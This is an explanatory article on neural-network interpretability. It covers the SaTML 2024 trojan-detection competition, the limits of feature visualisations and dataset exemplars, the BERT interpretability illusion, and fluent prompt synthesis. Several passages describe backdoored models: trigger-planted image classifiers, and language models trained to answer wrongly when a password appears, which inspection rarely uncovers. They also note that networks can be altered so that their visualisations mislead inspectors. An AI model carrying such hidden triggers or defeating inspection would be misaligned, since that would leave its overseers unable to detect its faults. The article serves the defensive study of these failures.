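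The case is weaker for natural-feature triggers, because some ordinary photographs contain forks. The researchers set their fork detector to select about one training image in 1,500. If forks are equally common in the 50,000 validation images, about 33 of those contain one. The trigger works 31% of the time, so the network would label about ten of them as cicadas, compared with 50 images of real cicadas in the set. The strongest exemplars might all be insects, but an inspector who looked through the network's mistakes could well notice the forks.

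Someone with the altered training set would find the fault even more easily. The selected images were relabelled, so the "cicada" class would contain roughly 850 photographs of forks and about 1,300 of cicadas. A handful of images chosen at random from that class would probably include a fork. Both estimates are rough and do not come from the paper, but the paper includes the same condition in its argument, that dataset-based methods fail unless the data contain the trigger.

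When the data show a fault, people can use real images to find it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a labeller looked at ten components of the network's activations for each ImageNet class, with one synthetic image and five training images for each component. After a second labeller checked the results, 322 features remained across 233 classes. The network associated each of these features with a class although the feature was not part of it. The labeller accepted a feature only if the training images consistently showed it, so this procedure would miss any fault absent from the data.

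People do not always find a fault even when the data contain evidence of it. The closest measured test is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which trained dog-breed classifiers to rely on an added signal, such as a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The study divided 200 people among several kinds of explanation and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use. One kind of explanation showed the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

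People who saw these images without a warning about possible signals gave a median rating of 3 to both sound and faulty classifiers. Those who saw only the predictions gave both a median of 4. The training images made people more cautious but did not help them tell the classifiers apart. The method selects images for one prediction rather than for a unit or class, and can easily miss the signal if the photograph being explained lacks it, so this is not quite a test of natural exemplars.

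People can also misread a clear set of examples. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested groups of real images on which a network may do badly. A description that fitted most images in a group did not necessarily identify the ones on which the network failed, and different people formed different hypotheses from the same group.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became the basis of a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had six months, until March 2024, to beat the combined survey's 49% with a new method. They submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers surveyed 100 people in the same way as before. In a second challenge, entrants could use any method to name four more natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret.

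The final ranking comes from MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's page:

| Entry | What it produces | Place in the survey | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained generator | 1st | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Images refined by a diffusion model, with captions | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Words | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
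| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Images with a very weak prior | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Real images | not ranked | 1 of 4 |

Yun's team set a new record with a further development of the retrained generator from the original study. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, their report on the competition, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) conclude that the two rounds of surveys together found successful methods for every patch and natural-feature trigger, but for none of the style triggers. For example, the captions that Moore and Shriver published for FEUD mention a fork and a clownfish where those were the triggers, but the caption for the elephant-skin style describes a plate of food with bananas. Casper, Yun and colleagues do not settle whether current methods are too weak to reconstruct styles or whether crowd workers could not recognise them anyway.

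The output for "drum" is high for ordinary drums, so an image that maximises it may show a drum and no trace of the trigger. Several entrants had to deal with this problem. Tagade and Rumbelow found that the ordinary features of a class tended to hide the planted one. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 both penalise images that resemble the class itself. Nguyen's wrong guesses with SNAFUE may reflect the same problem, since they included a barrel for the drum, where the correct answer was a carrot, and boxing gloves for the punching bag, where it was a potted plant.

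The secret triggers are a closer match to real inspection, because entrants had no list of options. But the inspectors were specialists and not crowd workers, and there were only four triggers. One of the two perfect scores also came from a method that synthesises no images. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes how a trained linear layer turns a word's CLIP vector into a direction v in the inspected network's activations. The network's sensitivity to the word is then:

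S = ∇h(a)·v

Here a stands for the activations, h(a) is the output for the class, and ∇h(a) is its gradient. A large S means moving the activations towards "carrot" would quickly raise the output for "drum". Nicolson ranked words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was.

Yun's team also compared the altered network with an unaltered one, so both entries that found all four triggers used such a comparison. It filters out most of the associations that any ImageNet classifier would learn. An inspector who has only the suspect network would need another way to separate those associations from the fault.

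## How each kind of evidence can give a false picture

In a network without planted faults, an inspector can settle on a wrong interpretation and have no reason to doubt it. A feature visualisation may activate a unit in a way that photographs never do, and dataset examples may reflect what the dataset contains more than what the unit responds to.

### Different routes to the same activation

Two images can activate an output unit equally strongly while producing very different activations in earlier layers. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether this happens with feature visualisations. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and used the standard method from *Feature Visualization* to make ten images for each class's output unit in InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good visualisation of "cat" should show typical parts of a cat, such as paws,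 and so activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualisation of its class (s_vis). The two kinds of photograph pair provide a scale for the visualisations:

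r = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

An r of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and an r of 0 means it resembles those photographs no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, then r is 0.2.

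The similarity measure r stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, a visualisation of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is almost inevitable because the optimisation targets the last layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

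Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail. They are more concerned about the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. To test whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, they repeated the analysis with NINCO, a set of photographs that show nothing from ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, the network still processed two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object more similarly than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of the same class. Ordinary unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result.

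The correlation compares every value in a layer individually, one for each channel at each position (802,816 in the largest layer), so a visualisation that repeats a cat's eye across the whole image could score low even if it activates the right channels. Differences in position probably explain only part of the gap, because photographs also show cats in different places, which lowers s_same. Comparing each channel's average activation across positions would show how much of the gap they explain.

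This result could explain why people predicted activations less well from synthetic images than from photographs. If a visualisation activates the unit through patterns that photographs lack, a person who learns those patterns will look for the wrong thing in the query images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this explanation, which is plausible but untested. They didn't examine whether people do worst on the units whose visualisations differ most from photographs, and their check covers output units, while Borowski and colleagues used units inside the network.

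*Feature Accentuation* repeated the check with visualisations that start from a photograph instead of noise. On average, these resembled photographs of the class more closely than the photographs resembled one another. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the original photograph, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary feature visualisations. Part of the similarity is by design, since the penalty directly favours natural activations in an early layer.

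Natural activations also don't guarantee a correct interpretation. *Feature Accentuation* shows an iguana photograph that was edited to activate the output units the original had inhibited most. One edit added details of a school bus, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana.

### What an optimised image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when feature visualisations are certain to allow good predictions. They treat a unit as a function that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the optimisation works perfectly, so an observer knows one image with the highest activation, one with the lowest, and both activations. The observer can then use any rule to predict the unit's activation for other images.

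An observer who ignores both images and guesses the midpoint between the maximum and minimum activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the observer knows only that f is a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is a possible unit with the same two extreme images and activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The observer cannot even be sure of telling whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

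An example with two pixels shows the problem. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and there are two candidate units:

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 1 − x₂

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. An observer who sees only these two images cannot tell f from g, even though f is 1 and g is 0 when both pixels are white. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face.

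The functions in the example are affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An affine function of a single number is predictable from its extremes because two points determine a straight line. Constant functions are predictable too. With two or more inputs, even affine functions are not guaranteed to be predictable from their extremes, although Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could restore this guarantee. There is also no guarantee for convex functions, or for functions that only rise as their inputs increase. An observer who knows that the activation changes very slowly from one image to the next may be able to tell which extreme is closer.

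Neural networks are far less restricted than any of these. Many common ones are piecewise affine, meaning they apply different affine functions in different regions of the input space, and a large enough network can represent any piecewise affine function. Knowing that a unit belongs to a neural network therefore rules out very few of the alternatives that fit its two extreme images.

The theorem concerns the worst case. An error on any grid of pixels counts, even a grid that nobody would show the network, so the theorem doesn't predict that people will do badly with real units and photographs. In most of the experiments, they did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because an observer's way of reading visualisations may happen to suit a particular unit. But the observer can't know this in advance, and it is still unknown how often training produces units for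 which that reading is wrong.

The argument also applies to natural exemplars, since two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still behave differently on the rest. It is therefore a reason to distrust the most strongly activating inputs of both kinds, and doesn't favour exemplars over synthesised inputs.

If the theory holds in practice, units that behave more like affine functions should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units that had human scores from the study of nine networks. They measured how sharply the gradient changed direction over the first steps of an optimisation. Units with smaller changes tended to have higher human scores, with a correlation of −0.36 (p = .001). How far the whole optimisation path departed from a straight line was not related to the scores (0.02), so they call the evidence preliminary.

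All of this assumes an honest network. Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead.

### Exemplars that change with the dataset

Natural exemplars are natural images, so they pass the layer-by-layer check by definition. They can mislead in another way, which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered in a language model and described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a unit. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels.

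The sentences that activate unit 221 most strongly follow a different pattern in each dataset. Those from Quora ask about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they describe historical events and begin with a date. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had looked at only one source would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to suspect that the other sources would show different ones.

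To see how common this is, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen unit. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction (a random weighted combination of the 768 numbers). The rest contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not whether they were strongly activating or random.

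| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top for a unit | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| The top for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| The whole source, at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in the strongest sentences also covered more of each set, nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four sources. This average comes from a small sample, since each source contributed only five to eight of the 25 sets.

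The sentences that most strongly activated a random direction shared a pattern as often as those that most strongly activated a single unit, even though nobody expects a random direction to represent a concept. A coherent set of examples is therefore weak evidence that the inspector has found something the network uses as a single feature.

One of three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest is that each source covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from BERT's vectors, so the sentences that activate a unit most strongly come from a different region of the vector space in each source.

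This explains why the patterns differ. The researchers think patterns appear at all because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one question about a song is extreme in some direction, other questions about songs will probably be extreme too, whatever the direction represents. As evidence, they compared the distances among a direction's strongest sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern than when they had not (p = .0004).

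The third cause is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set, while another reported 0.56. Unusual sentences also contribute. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

BERT has some directions that are consistent across sources, but most of what a unit appeared to track in one source did not hold in the others. The researchers divided each source into five bands of activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of unit-word combinations showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four sources.

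The exemplars gave a fair picture of their own source, so an inspector who looked for songs could do well at predicting unit 221's activation on more questions from Quora. The mistake would be to apply that interpretation to other text. The experiments on image networks could not have detected this mistake, because they took both reference and query images from ImageNet. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test images, and they studied individual units and random directions in one model, so it is unclear how often sparse autoencoder features would show the same illusion.

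### Synthesising text

Synthesising text could avoid exemplars' dependence on the dataset, but it is harder than synthesising images. An image can be made slightly brighter, but a language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words, and no token is partway between "dog" and "cat". The model converts each token into a vector, and a researcher can use gradient ascent on these vectors. However, the resulting vectors usually match no token, and replacing each one with the nearest token's vector can destroy the activation.

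Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements. For each position in a prompt, it estimates how much every other token would raise the objective. Their procedure makes 32 variants of a prompt, each with one token replaced by one of the 512 most promising candidates, runs them through the model and keeps the best. It repeats this 300 times, restarting occasionally because it easily gets stuck.

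The gradient is a rough guide because it describes small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the replacements suggested by a closely related method. Within the pool of candidates, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranking, although the largest gains tended to come from near the top.

With no other constraint, the result is gibberish, the textual counterpart of speckle. Thompson and colleagues counter it with a penalty that works like the regulariser for images. With a(t) for the activation that a prompt t of n tokens produces, they maximise:

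L(t) = a(t) − λS(t), where S(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. S(t), the *cross-entropy*, is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens in the text. The researchers use S(t) to measure fluency, which they use as a proxy for realism.

Two of their prompts show the trade-off. One ends in "so for example", reads almost like ordinary English, and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The other is mostly a jumble of symbols and fragments, with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The jumble scores higher when λ is 0.5 (6.1 to 5.6), but the fluent prompt scores higher when λ is 1 (3.9 to 2.0). No single λ suits every unit, so the procedure optimises for eight values at once and lets the inspector choose among the results.

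One unit in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues compared synthesised prompts from 60 runs with the unit's 64 strongest examples in 500 million tokens of text. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of ordinary text, the synthesised prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples. They also revealed responses that would be hard to find by searching, such as to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations like "ie for example".

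The unit also shows how the strongest inputs can mislead. Nearly all prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many other prompts produced activations up to 5. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the main pattern.

A broader test was less favourable to synthesis. For 50 random directions in each of seven layers, the researchers compared synthesised prompts with the best examples from 100 million tokens. The synthesised prompts reached higher activations when they could be gibberish, but the dataset examples did slightly better when the prompts had to be about as predictable as ordinary text.

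### Newer methods, and what they measured

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) made synthesised prompts more fluent by having other language models rewrite parts of them during the search. On features from sparse autoencoders, their prompts beat the strongest dataset examples in about 95% to 97% of cases. They allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9, so some of these prompts were probably far from ordinary text.

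In some cases, synthesised inputs corrected a false picture. The strongest dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but synthesised prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading published description, and synthesised prompts showed that it responded mostly to the number "1".

Synthesis can also miss inputs that trigger a behaviour. Graham and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then optimised prompts to produce wrong answers. They recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. A partial password does not change the model's behaviour, so a search that replaces one token at a time gets no signal that it is getting closer.

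Fluency may not make prompts easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 sparse autoencoder features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to an existing method made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). The test used only one penalty strength, so a different one might have helped. The raters also saw the dataset examples and a description of the feature, so they judged whether a prompt fitted an interpretation they already had.

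None of these studies measured how accurately people predict activations from synthesised prompts. Graham and colleagues asked people only about fluency. Other recent work evaluates verbal explanations of features. *SAGE* (2025) uses language models to write the explanations and scores them partly by how well they predict activations on new text. In one of the tests in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and picks which of three sets of texts were generated with that feature amplified. There is therefore no equivalent yet for text of the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, and the higher activations of synthesised prompts are not a substitute for one.

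### What an inspector can check

The BERT study's main recommendation is to use several datasets. These need to differ in kind, because two samples of questions from Quora would probably show the same songs. An inspector can write down an interpretation after seeing exemplars from one dataset, then use it to predict which inputs from another will activate the unit. The inspector can also look at sets of random inputs mixed in with the real ones, without knowing which are which. If the random sets seem to have a pattern too, the inspector is finding patterns too easily.

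Weaker activations need a separate check, because people's accuracy falls quickly as activations become less extreme. The inspector can draw examples from several bands of activation and see whether the interpretation still fits, or count how often a word occurs in each band, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. For the "example" unit in Pythia-12B, such a check would show at what activation levels the pattern stops holding. *SAGE* also tests in the opposite direction, by writing new text that fits the explanation and seeing whether the feature responds.

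The inspector can check synthetic images with the layer-by-layer comparison. Geirhos and colleagues designed it for output units, using photographs from the unit's class and from other classes. For a unit inside the network, the inspector could use its strongest exemplars in place of the same-class photographs and random photographs in place of the others. If the visualisation resembles the exemplars no more than random photographs do, the inspector should treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them on real images. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm an interpretation.

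A visualisation can pass the comparison and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow in a meadow would pass, and the unit's dataset examples would also show cows. The inspector would need a photograph of grass without a cow to find out what the unit responds to.
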